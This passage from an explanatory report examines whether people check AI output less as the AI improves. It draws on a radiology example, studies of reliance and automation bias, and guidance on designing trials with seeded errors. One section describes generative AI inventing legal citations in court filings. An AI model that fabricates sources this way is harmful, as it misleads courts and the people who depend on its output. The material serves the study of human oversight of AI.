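| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |

Recruiters with the 85 per cent AI spent nearly 40 per cent less time on each application than those with the 75 per cent AI, but about as long as recruiters with no AI. The mediocre AI seems to have made people slow down and think, more than the good one made them less attentive. The number of clicks, which shows how much of each application they opened, hardly differed.

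*Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) argues that the evidence about accuracy is much weaker. The gap between the two imperfect AIs is one percentage point, which could be chance by Dell'Acqua's own test (p = 0.52). The gap is clearer only on a ten-point scale that also accounts for recruiters' confidence, where the scores were about 7.4 and 7.2 (p = 0.05 or 0.06). Recruiters with the better AI did about two points better than those with no AI, though this could also be chance. Collins quotes a popular account in which they did worse, which is incorrect.

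Collins also objects to the instructions, which described the 85 per cent AI as performing "very well" with "a few" mistakes and the 75 per cent AI as performing "well" with "some" mistakes. Nobody can tell whether recruiters reacted to the number or to the wording. Collins suspects they reacted to the wording and doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, but is more optimistic about the result for time and effort. If the suspicion is right, a hospital should worry about how the vendor's announcement describes the product, as well as about the product itself.

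Collins's most damaging point is that the 85 per cent AI, working alone, would have beaten three of the four groups of recruiters by about ten points and roughly tied with the fourth, which had a perfect AI. Collins would take the recruiters off simple prediction tasks like this one, and on these figures it's hard to disagree.

The results also give a rough estimate of how often recruiters made each kind of mistake. A final decision is right if the recruiter followed a right answer or overrode a wrong one, so the final accuracy and the share of advice followed together imply both rates. Out of 100 applications, recruiters with the 75 per cent AI accepted about 1 of its 25 errors and wrongly overrode about 23 of its 75 right answers. Those with the 85 per cent AI accepted about 7 of its 15 errors and wrongly overrode about 18 of its 85 right answers. The exact numbers deserve little weight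 because the inputs are regression estimates. It is also hard to believe that people who were wrong 28 per cent of the time alone caught 24 errors out of 25. The pattern still matches the hospital's calculation. With the better AI, people let more errors through but wrongly overrode fewer right answers, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

Dell'Acqua reports that the weaker AI's advantage came from experienced recruiters. Their accuracy rose by about 3 points with the weaker AI and about 1 point with the stronger one, while less experienced recruiters gained more from the stronger AI. The subgroups are small and the differences uncertain, but they fit the idea that the best checkers lose the most accuracy when they stop checking.

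The experiment compared different people during an hour of paid work. It didn't follow anyone through an upgrade, so it can't show how quickly checking falls or the level at which it settles.

### Why careful people miss rare errors

A radiologist can spend as long as before on every scan and still miss a larger share of the AI's errors because those errors have become rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy, without AI. When 10 per cent of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51 per cent of them. As cancerous cells became more common, the students missed a smaller share of them and raised more false alarms. Researchers have found the same pattern in radiology and airport baggage screening.

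These students had to judge every image, and they knew how common the cancerous cells were. Epping and colleagues attribute the effect to systematic biases in how people evaluate what they see, and such biases don't go away when a manager orders everyone to keep checking. Applying this result to AI errors is an inference, but a plausible one, because wrong outputs are the rare target for a person checking an AI. The lower rate of false alarms suggests that people would also override correct outputs less often.

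Adding more checkers may not help. When Epping and colleagues combined the students' judgements by majority vote in groups of seven, mistakes usually fell, but misses rose when only 10 per cent of cells were cancerous. If the typical person misses more than half the targets, a majority vote in a larger group is more likely to miss them too. A hospital that has several radiologists vote to catch an AI's rarer errors could have the same problem, since all of them would be used to the AI being right nearly every time.

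How far checking falls also depends on how steady the AI's reliability is. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people fly a simulated aircraft, steering and managing fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engines for faults. The system's reliability stayed constant for some people and alternated between high and low for others. People with the constant system missed more of the faults it failed to catch. People who had nothing to do except monitor did well whether or not the reliability varied.

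An update that makes an AI more consistent as well as more accurate could therefore reduce monitoring both by making errors rarer and by removing the periods of poor performance that reminded people to check. Applying results from a simulated cockpit to a radiology reading room is a large extrapolation, but radiologists with a long queue of scans are more like the participants who had to fly while monitoring than those who only monitored.

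### When reliance ignores accuracy

A better AI leads people to rely on it more only if they have some way of knowing that it is better. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with an AI that argued for an answer. The AI was always right, always wrong or right half the time. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the always-right AI persuaded them 67 per cent of the time and the always-wrong AI 21 per cent. When they didn't, the always-right AI persuaded them 38 per cent of the time and the always-wrong AI 48 per cent.

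People relied heavily on the AI from the start, and relied on it less only after they saw evidence of mistakes. In a workplace where nobody finds out whether the AI was right, people can't see how accurate it is, so better accuracy alone may not reduce checking, and a worse version may not increase it. Dell'Acqua's recruiters, by contrast, were told how accurate their AI was and got a round of feedback, and they did follow the better AI more often.

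Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested reliance on an AI using questions it nearly always got wrong. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and always let them decline to answer. In one experiment, 44 per cent of responses were "I don't know" without AI, and 3 per cent when people could consult it. In another, access to the AI cut correct answers from 28 to 10 per cent and raised average confidence from about 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale.

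Financial stakes helped a little. When people with the AI won 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, they consulted it less often and got 17 per cent right instead of 10, but they were barely more likely to say "I don't know". In a later experiment, reminding people of the stakes before every question raised the share of "I don't know" answers from 2 to 8 per cent among those with the AI, compared with 41 per cent among those with the same stakes but no AI. The effect also persisted when the advice appeared on screen unrequested, as a scan-reading aid's mark does.

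The participants were answering film trivia, with no record of the AI's past answers and little besides their own memory to check it against. The experiments show that people can rely on an AI's answer without good reason when it appears on the screen, but not how a professional with the original scan in front of her would behave. Radiologists might also stop saying "I don't know" when the AI gives an answer. In a hospital, a radiologist who doesn't know asks a colleague to look at the scan, and counting how often radiologists check the AI wouldn't show that they had stopped asking for help.

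People can also fail to respond to accuracy because they trust themselves too much. The University of Milano-Bicocca paper *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* describes two experiments in which 89 people took advice from seven artificial advisers, some better than the participants and some worse. Participants took too little account of these differences and consistently overweighted their own judgement. Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checkers also made too little use of the AI's predictions, yet they put in less effort when its confidence was high. An assessor therefore can't assume that staff who distrust the AI are still checking it carefully.

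### Where to expect a large fall

None of this gives the uncaught share for version B, but it helps narrow the range. A useful first step is to work out how much checking it takes to catch one error. If a proper check takes three minutes and catches 70 per cent of the AI's errors, a radiologist using version A spends about 43 minutes checking for every error she finds. With version B, she would spend about 86. If checking is a separate step that takes time away from waiting patients, many radiologists will decide that it isn't worth doing. If she has to read the whole scan for her report anyway, looking for the AI's mistakes adds little work, so the update gives her less reason to stop looking for them.

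Checking is likely to fall further if radiologists know that B is better. In a department where outcomes take months to come back, they will probably learn this first from the vendor's announcement. An assessor should read the announcement and consider what staff will take "half the errors" to mean. If they take it to mean that B is almost never wrong, they may cut their checking as if its error rate were 1 per cent when it is 5. When a better AI leads to worse results, Qi and Wang attribute this to the same kind of overrating.

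The kinds of errors B still makes also matter. If they have low confidence scores or occur in a recognisable kind of scan, radiologists can keep checking those scans and safely skip many of the others. If B no longer makes the obvious mistakes but still makes confident ones scattered across ordinary scans, no single scan seems worth a second look. The vendor's test results, broken down by confidence and type of scan, would show which is the case.

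Checking is more likely to fall only slightly where people hardly check now, where they never learn how accurate the AI is and nobody tells them it has improved, or where they would personally lose a lot by letting an error through.

The assessor should make separate forecasts for staff with different workloads and different skill at catching errors, since an average could hide a group that has stopped checking entirely. For the radiologists in the example, a realistic forecast might be that 40 to 75 per cent of errors will go uncaught. That range includes the break-even point, so the hospital can't approve B on the forecast alone.

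## Measuring how much people rely on the version in use

Measuring how the radiologists use version A gives the hospital's assessor real figures for the calculation and a baseline for judging B after the update. Recording should start before anyone announces B, since the announcement may change how the radiologists check A's output. Each figure also needs a note of the version, the mix of scans and the staff's workload at the time, because otherwise nobody could later tell what caused a change.

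| Measure | What an assessor can learn from it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | How often the final decision matches the AI's output | Whether the output was right, and what the person would have decided alone |
| Override rate | How often people reject the output | Whether they were right to reject it |
| Time per case | Whether people have sped up | Whether they skipped a check or had an easier case |
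| Source opened | Whether the evidence was on the screen | Whether anyone read it |
| Share approved automatically | How many outputs take effect without a decision on each one | Whether someone is watching in another way |
| Uncaught share | How many of the AI's errors get through | Whether people check less or the remaining errors are harder to see |

### Why agreement rises on its own

Of these measures, the agreement rate is the easiest to get from a log and also to misread. People accept right answers more often than wrong ones, so agreement rises when an AI gives more right answers, even if people behave as they did before. In the middle column below, the radiologists treat B as they treated A, accepting 30 per cent of its wrong answers and overriding 2 per cent of its right ones. In the last column, they check less, as in the original example.

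| Out of 10,000 scans | Version A | Version B, same habits | Version B, less checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 8,820 | 9,310 | about 9,450 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 300 | 150 | 350 |
| Agreement rate | 91.2% | 94.6% | 98.0% |
| Uncaught share | 30% | 30% | 70% |

Half of the rise in agreement from 91.2 to 98.0 per cent would have happened with no change in behaviour. A manager who saw agreement reach 94.6 per cent might accuse the staff of complacency, even though only half as many errors were getting through as before.

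A radiologist who never looks at the AI's answers will still agree with them more often as the AI improves. If she is right on 90 per cent of scans and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, she will agree with it on 82 per cent of scans when its accuracy is 90 per cent, and on 86 per cent when its accuracy rises to 95 per cent.

The same agreement rate can also result in very good or very bad decisions. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and people who follow it two-thirds of the time. They get every case right if they reject exactly its wrong answers, but only one in three if they reject only right answers.

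The override rate is 100 per cent minus the agreement rate, so it has the same fault. Checking whether each override was right helps, but the result is still easy to misread. Under A, the radiologists override 880 marks a year, 700 of them rightly. With B and the same habits, they would override 540, 350 of them rightly. The share of overrides that were right would fall from 80 to 65 per cent, even though the radiologists' judgement had not got worse.

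### Time and clicks

Average time per case doesn't show how much time each case got. An average of four minutes per scan could mean four minutes on every scan, or eight minutes on half of them and almost nothing on the rest. It is more useful to count the scans that a radiologist signs off faster than anyone could read them. Time and clicks also don't always change together, as Dell'Acqua's study of recruiters found.

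When doctors work from summaries, the most important thing to log is whether they opened the patient's record, because an allergy missing from the summary appears only there. Opening the record doesn't prove that they read it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who made more use of the underlying evidence reported relying less on the AI, while people who made more use of the AI's explanations reported relying on it more. A log should therefore count clicks on the source separately from clicks on the explanation. We can't tell from this correlation whether reading the evidence makes people more sceptical or whether sceptical people are more likely to read it. In the same study, people's self-reported reliance accounted for only about 18 per cent of the variation in how often they followed the AI, so a questionnaire about trust can't replace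 the log.

### Switching to right advice and resisting wrong advice

To find out whether the AI changed someone's mind, an assessor has to know what the person thought before seeing its answer. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore had people answer twice, before and after the advice. They kept only the cases in which the first answer and the advice differed and one of them was right, and calculated two shares:

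*relative AI reliance = switches to right advice ÷ cases where the person was wrong and the advice right*

*relative self-reliance = refusals of wrong advice ÷ cases where the person was right and the advice wrong*

Someone who always follows the AI scores 100 per cent on relative AI reliance and zero on relative self-reliance. A perfect judge of advice scores 100 per cent on both.

In the experiment, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was 86 per cent accurate in general, but Schemmer and colleagues chose the 16 reviews so that it was right on only half of them. Without explanations, people switched to right advice 29.6 per cent of the time and to wrong advice 28.1 per cent of the time. Schemmer and colleagues took the 71.9 per cent refusal of wrong advice as a sign that people could recognise it, but people kept their own answers almost as often when the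 advice was right. When the AI highlighted the words behind its verdict, people switched to right advice 38.9 per cent of the time and to wrong advice 30.5 per cent of the time. This widened the gap from 1.5 to 8.4 percentage points, though the rise in switching to right advice was only just significant (p = 0.05).

A single figure for how often people follow the AI doesn't show whether they follow it in the right cases. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the switch fraction as the share of disagreements in which the person moves to the AI's answer, which would have been about 29 per cent for the people without explanations. A combined score can also rise when people get no better at rejecting wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but people overrode wrong advice about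 40 per cent of the time without explanations and 38 per cent with them.

Schemmer's two shares leave out errors that the person would have made without the AI, such as missing a tumour that the AI also misses. The patient is harmed just the same, so the hospital still needs to measure the uncaught share. Schemmer's shares can help explain why the uncaught share has risen. If radiologists reject wrong advice as often as before, B's remaining errors are probably ones that they always missed. If they reject it less often, they are deferring to the AI more.

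Asking a radiologist for her own answer before she sees the AI's mark changes the behaviour under study, because she then has to look at the scan. The hospital could ask for this on a small random sample of scans, though those scans would probably get more care than the rest. It can't take a baseline from published experiments. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found that 20 used lay people or crowd workers, and that researchers have rarely followed how reliance develops over time.

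### Relying too much, or on the wrong cases

A radiologist may follow the AI about as often as she should, but on the wrong scans. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) separate the loss this causes from the loss caused by following the AI too often or too rarely.

Suppose the radiologist and the AI disagree on 100 scans, and exactly one of them is right each time. Eighty of the scans are ordinary, and the AI is right on 60 of them. The other 20 show metal implants, and the AI is right on only 5 of those. The radiologist makes 65 right decisions if she always follows the AI and 35 if she always follows her own judgement. The best rule is to follow the AI on the ordinary scans and her own judgement on the implant scans, which gives 75 right decisions. Under that rule she follows the AI 80 per cent of the time.

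Now suppose she does go with the AI 80 per cent of the time, but pays no attention to implants. On average she makes 59 right decisions, fewer than if she had followed the AI on everything. A colleague who always follows it makes 65. Guo and colleagues split each shortfall like this:

*best possible − actual = (best possible − best at this reliance level) + (best at this reliance level − actual)*

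The left-hand bracket is the reliance loss, and the right-hand bracket is the discrimination loss. Her shortfall of 16 decisions is all discrimination loss because her reliance level is already ideal. Telling her to trust the AI less would not help, since she needs to know about the implants. His shortfall of 10 is all reliance loss because nobody who always follows the AI could do better. To make different tasks comparable, Guo and colleagues also divide both losses by the most that combining the two judgements could add, which here is 10 decisions.

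Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment with law school admission questions. The original researchers had suspected that explanations made people rely too much on the AI. People did rely on it more than was ideal, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the gap between their performance and the ideal came from accepting the AI's answers on the wrong questions. The size of that gap is uncertain because Guo and colleagues estimated the ideal from the experiment's own data, which tends to exaggerate what an ideal person could achieve. A coarser estimate supported the same conclusions.

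### How many errors the uncaught share requires

To measure the uncaught share directly, experts have to re-read a random sample of scans, including those on which the radiologist and the AI agreed. A better AI makes fewer errors, so the sample has to be larger to include enough of them. If B is wrong on 5 per cent of scans, a sample of 400 contains about 20 errors. If 14 of them went uncaught, the estimate is 70 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 48 to 85 per cent, so the true share could be above or below the 60 per cent break-even.

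Estimating this to within about ten percentage points takes about 80 errors, which means 1,600 scans if the AI is wrong 5 per cent of the time and 8,000 if it is wrong 1 per cent of the time. The number of scans needed is one practical reason for using seeded errors.

### A coding agent with fewer approvals and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) illustrates how many questions usage data can leave unanswered. It covers Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs code. By default, users had to approve each action, but they could let the agent act without asking. Users with fewer than 50 sessions gave it full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn lasts from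 when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

Anthropic thinks the rise in automatic approval reflects a different kind of oversight rather than less oversight. New users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible for software, which people can test before they release it.

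The interruptions are weak evidence for it, though. Only 32 per cent of them were to supply corrections or missing technical context. Another 17 per cent came because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, and some users interrupted because they already had the help they needed. Anthropic points out that experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more input. A person who approves each step can stop the agent by refusing, so some of the extra interruptions may only replace refusals.

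The most experienced users may have been different from the start. The figures on experience cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out in February had averaged about five a day. Most beginners presumably never get that far, so part of the rise in automatic approval may reflect who kept using the product rather than anyone changing their habits.

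On Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build agents, people were involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, because the automated classifier sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Anthropic attributes the drop to approving each step becoming impractical as the number of steps grows. Even if that is true, people are still less involved in the work that is hardest to check.

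Among Anthropic's staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Interventions could have fallen because there was less to correct or because staff had become less watchful, and telling which depends on the initial success rate. If the rate rose from 20 to 40 per cent, failures fell by a quarter and interventions by nearly 40 per cent, so people intervened less often per failure. If it rose from 45 to 90 per cent, failures fell by more than 80 per cent, so people intervened more often per failure. Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, so a mistake that neither it nor the user noticed could count as a success.

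Someone would have to compare the bugs found later in code from similar tasks, with and without step-by-step approval, to choose between the two readings. Newer usage figures will be even harder to interpret because an automated check now reviews actions by default on most plans and blocks the risky ones, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A jump in automatic approval may therefore reflect the company's settings more than users' trust, so an assessor should record the defaults along with the behaviour.

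### Counting invented citations in court

Many organisations count incidents because those are the errors that somebody noticed. Suppose the hospital's staff eventually discover and report one in 50 uncaught errors. Version A's 300 errors would lead to about 6 reports a year and version B's 350 to about 7, which is too small a difference to tell the versions apart.

Courts provide a much larger count. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in cases where generative AI invented material, usually citations to nonexistent cases. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) counts 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 in mid-December. The software vendor Vaquill found 2,184 on 12 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States. AI models improved greatly over the same period.

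A running total can only go up, so new cases per day are a better guide. They averaged just under three between June and December 2025 and about five from then until October 2026, an increase of about three-quarters. The rate of detected inventions per AI-written filing rose only if the number of those filings grew by less than that.

Nobody has a good count of those filings. AI may be flooding state courthouses, but the title of Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* calls proving it "another matter". *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96 per cent of summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80 per cent a year earlier. But most of the cases in the database involve people representing themselves, whom the survey didn't cover. The share of people who use AI also doesn't show how many filings each of them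 makes with it.

Courts may also have become better at noticing AI fabrications. eDiscovery Today doubts that this explains the growth in cases, since nobody has found a batch of older ones. But judges have little reason to reopen old filings, so closer scrutiny would mostly turn up recent cases. The counts also depend on what each tracker includes. Charlotin includes some decisions in which AI use was only alleged, and Lee's (2026) British tracker, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, reached 100 by counting suspected cases as well as confirmed ones.

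An invented case is also unusually easy to expose, since anyone can check whether it exists. A better model might cite only real cases and still misstate what the judges decided. The database could then grow more slowly while lawyers let more serious errors through.

### Asking people whether they check

Surveys can capture people's reasons, which logs don't record. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75 per cent said they checked AI output at least sometimes, and a quarter described comparing it with other sources. Those who didn't check said the task was unimportant, they trusted the AI, or checking defeated the purpose of using AI to save time. Some had checked at first and stopped as they came to trust it.

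Another 11 per cent said they checked when an answer looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. People who do this catch fewer errors as the errors become less obvious, even if they never drop the habit. Kelley and colleagues also warn that they may skip checking when the only errors are hard to spot.

*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) reports a survey of 380 law students in India. More than four in five knew that filing invented cases could put them in contempt of court, but 52.6 per cent said they only sometimes cross-checked AI output. Students who had come across invented citations several times scored 4.2 out of 5 on checking, compared with 2.8 for students who never had. Perhaps bad experiences teach people to check, in which case people using a better AI would have fewer chances to learn this. But students who check more will also find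 more invented citations, and a survey taken at one time can't separate the two explanations. The survey also used a convenience sample, so the percentages may not hold for other students.

Another way to measure reliance is to see how much people will bid to use a tool. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI tool that failed on one, three or five of ten diagrams. People then bid for the chance to use it themselves and win 50 cents if the diagram came out right. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. If people had expected the tool to succeed as often as it just had, and had cared only about the money, they would have bid up to about 45, 35 and 25 cents. Bids fell as the tool failed more often, but by much less than these amounts did. Some of the gap may come from people's doubts about the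 prompts they had to write.

Asking the hospital's radiologists whether they usually check the AI would mostly measure how careful they believe they are. The assessor would do better to ask whether they opened the earlier images for the last scan they signed, then compare their answers with the log.

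## Testing the new version with the people who will use it

The forecast did not settle whether version B would let more errors through than version A, so the hospital needs to test how its radiologists use B before switching. A trial on old scans can show this without risk to patients. Biopsies and follow-up have already shown which of those patients had disease, so the assessor can tell when the AI or the radiologist is wrong.

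### Five ways of reading the same scans

A complete trial compares radiologists alone, radiologists with version A, radiologists with version B, and each version alone. The versions alone need no participants, since the assessor only has to run the software on the scans. If unaided radiologists get 6 per cent of scans wrong, the hospital's illustrative figures come out like this, wrong overrides included:

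| Who decides | Wrong decisions per 10,000 scans |
|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 600 |
| Version A alone | 1,000 |
| Radiologists with A | 480 |
| Version B alone | 500 |
| Radiologists with B | 398 |

Suppose the radiologists with B had made 540 wrong decisions instead of 398. Someone who compared them only with unaided radiologists would call B a success. A comparison with A would show that the hospital would do better to keep A. Only a test of B by itself, with its 500 wrong decisions, would show that the radiologists' checking added more errors than it removed.

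Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians cases to diagnose, some with access to GPT-4 and some without. Access made no significant difference to their scores, although GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Had the trial not tested GPT-4 alone, its results might have suggested that the model had little to offer.

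Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the pairs did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The pairs beat people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better.

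In one of those experiments, the AI was 73 per cent accurate both at identifying birds and at spotting fake hotel reviews. People identified 81 per cent of the birds correctly alone and 90 per cent with the AI. They judged 55 per cent of the reviews correctly alone and 69 per cent with the AI, so they would have done better on the reviews by accepting all its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI on it.

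The hospital's radiologists are better than A and worse than B, so the average result suggests that they would do better with A than A does alone, but worse with B than B does alone. They could still do better with B than with A. The gain over people working alone was largest, at 0.74, where the AI was better than the people. But these are averages over very different tasks, and none of them shows what happens to the same people when their AI improves.

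Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI. People working with AI did better than people alone, by an effect size of 0.53, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35. The second figure is based on much less data, because only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes came with a measurement of the AI alone. The rest, more than nine in ten, could not show whether people made the AI's results worse.

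### Who takes part, and for how long

The participants should be a fair sample of the radiologists who will use B, including the ones who wouldn't volunteer, because a hospital that tests B only on its best readers will learn little about the others. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, a team's skill at answering questions didn't predict its skill at using AI. One strong team ignored good advice too often, one weak team followed bad advice too often, and middling teams struck the best balance. Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) likewise report in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI tools reliably predicts who will recover from an AI's mistakes.

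The assessor assigns radiologists to the versions at random and describes B in the words that all staff will later hear. If the vendor plans to announce "half the errors", the participants should read that too, since the wording may affect how much they check. They also need their usual queue and interruptions, because a radiologist with ten scans and a free afternoon will check more than she does under her normal workload.

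Giving radiologists enough time with B is harder to arrange. Those who have used A for a year have settled habits, while those who get B are new to it and may watch it closely out of curiosity or suspicion. A comparison in the first week can therefore make B look safer than it will be once habits settle. The assessor can track the share of B's errors that radiologists miss each week and continue the test until that share stops rising, but nobody can say beforehand how many weeks that will take.

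### New errors in familiar places

The trial should include scans that A got right and B gets wrong. People learn where an AI can be trusted, and an update can break what they have learned. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, showed that a more accurate version can make the pair perform worse for this reason. They measure the risk by the share of the old version's right answers that the new version keeps:

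*compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version gets right*

Suppose B fixes 800 of A's 1,000 errors and makes 300 new ones, so that it gets 500 scans wrong, as before. It keeps 8,700 of A's 9,000 right answers, so its compatibility is 96.7 per cent. The radiologists still catch 70 per cent of the 200 old errors, so 60 get through. But the 300 new errors are all on a kind of scan that A never got wrong, which the radiologists have stopped checking closely. If they accept 90 per cent of those errors, another 270 get through. Although the radiologists' habits haven't changed, they miss 330 errors in total, compared with 300 under A.

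A compatibility of 96.7 per cent can be falsely reassuring, because the measure counts every new error equally, whether or not people were still checking that kind of scan. Even full compatibility doesn't guarantee safety, because people may check less everywhere once they hear that B is better. The measure is useful because the assessor can calculate it before recruiting anyone, by running both versions on the same old scans. The assessor can then use the list of new errors to choose which scans to include in the trial.

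Developers can reduce the problem during training. On three high-stakes classification tasks, Bansal and colleagues found that ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates. They proposed penalizing errors that the old version didn't make. A heavier penalty makes the update more compatible but usually somewhat less accurate. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) fits the update to each user's own history, since two radiologists, for example, may have learned to trust A on different scans. That may suit a personal assistant better than a hospital, where a department would have to test a separate version for each radiologist.

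### How many errors a trial needs

The number of scans in a trial matters less than the number of AI errors among them. To find out how many it needs, the assessor chooses the rise in the uncaught share that the trial must be able to detect, from *p₁* to *p₂*. With *p̄* as the average of the two,

*errors per version = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²*

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent in a test that looks for changes in either direction. The 0.84 gives the trial an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise of that size if it is real. Detecting a rise from 30 to 50 per cent takes about 93 errors per version.

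| Uncaught share rises from 30% to | AI errors needed per version | Ordinary scans if the AI is wrong on 5% | Ordinary scans if the AI is wrong on 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 356 | 7,120 | 35,600 |
| 50% | 93 | 1,860 | 9,300 |
| 60% | 42 | 840 | 4,200 |

Detecting a rise doesn't settle whether to deploy B, since a true figure of 50 per cent would still be below the break-even of 60. The hospital needs about 191 of B's errors, or 3,820 ordinary scans, to show that the figure is below break-even, even if it treats the break-even as exactly known.

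All these figures assume that every answer is independent, as if a different radiologist had read each scan. In reality one radiologist may catch nearly everything and another hardly anything, so ten answers from the same person tell the assessor less than ten answers from ten people. The usual correction multiplies the number of errors by

*1 + (m − 1) × ρ*

where *m* is the number of AI errors each person sees and *ρ* measures how alike one person's answers are, from 0 (no more alike than anyone else's) to 1 (always the same). If *ρ* is 0.1 and each radiologist sees 10 errors, the 93 errors become about 177, and each version needs 18 radiologists. With only nine radiologists per version, the trial could never reach the equivalent of 93 independent answers, no matter how many scans they read.

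Few departments have 36 radiologists to spare. A smaller department can have each radiologist work with both versions, which removes much of the effect of differences between radiologists. But someone who has just spent a month with B may bring relaxed habits back to A, so half the group should start with A and half with B.

### Placing known errors among the AI's outputs

Seeding the test with known errors saves experts from re-reading 1,860 outputs to find the 93 that are wrong. The assessor already knows the right answer and only has to record whether the radiologist found it.

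Planted errors can also reduce the number of scans a radiologist has to read in a trial. At B's real error rate of 5 per cent, she has to read about 200 scans to encounter 10 errors. If the assessor makes one output in four wrong, she needs to read only 40. But if she notices that the AI is wrong 25 per cent of the time, she will check it far more than she would check B. A trial that keeps the total error rate at 5 per cent takes longer, but it measures how much she would check B.

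The most realistic errors to seed are B's own mistakes. If the assessor runs B on 10,000 old scans with known outcomes, B will get about 500 wrong. The trial can include extra missed cancers from this set, since they may be a small part of the 500 but matter most. Scans that A and B both get wrong in the same way are especially useful. If radiologists with B accept more of these shared errors than radiologists with A do, they must be checking less well, because the errors are equally hard to see in both groups.

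Invented errors are riskier to use than real ones, since the person who writes them may make them too obvious or too subtle. The assessor can check for this by comparing how often radiologists catch each kind. If they catch 80 per cent of the invented errors and 50 per cent of B's real ones, the test is too easy, and the hospital's calculation will use too low a figure for the share of errors that go uncaught.

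People can respond to an error in AI-written text in more ways than catching or missing it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites an earlier study that planted invented source content in a writing task and recorded whether people copied, added to, edited or corrected the AI's text. A doctor who rewrites half of a summary but leaves the wrong dose in place has edited the text without catching the error. The assessor has to decide before the trial which responses count as catching an error.

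Seeding errors when radiologists read old scans raises few ethical problems beyond their time and consent. In live work, it means deliberately giving a doctor false information about a real patient. The software must reveal the error before the report goes out, even if she is called away or the network fails. Using an invented patient avoids that danger but takes up minutes she could spend on a real one. Neither method seems defensible for urgent scans.

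To treat staff fairly, the hospital can tell them that some outputs will contain planted errors, without saying which, and promise not to use the results in appraisals. Knowing about the planted errors will probably make staff more careful, so the test may underestimate the share of errors they normally miss. Not telling them would give a more accurate figure, but they may resent being deceived, and the hospital could do it only once. For most hospitals, telling staff seems better, even if the estimate is slightly low.

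### What people do when the AI is wrong

Morey and colleagues tested the same people with good and bad AI predictions. They asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to rate their concern about patients in 10 past intensive-care cases. The participants worked without AI, with a predicted risk of an emergency, with notes marking the relevant data, or with both. They did well if they reported high concern for the emergency patients and low concern for the others.

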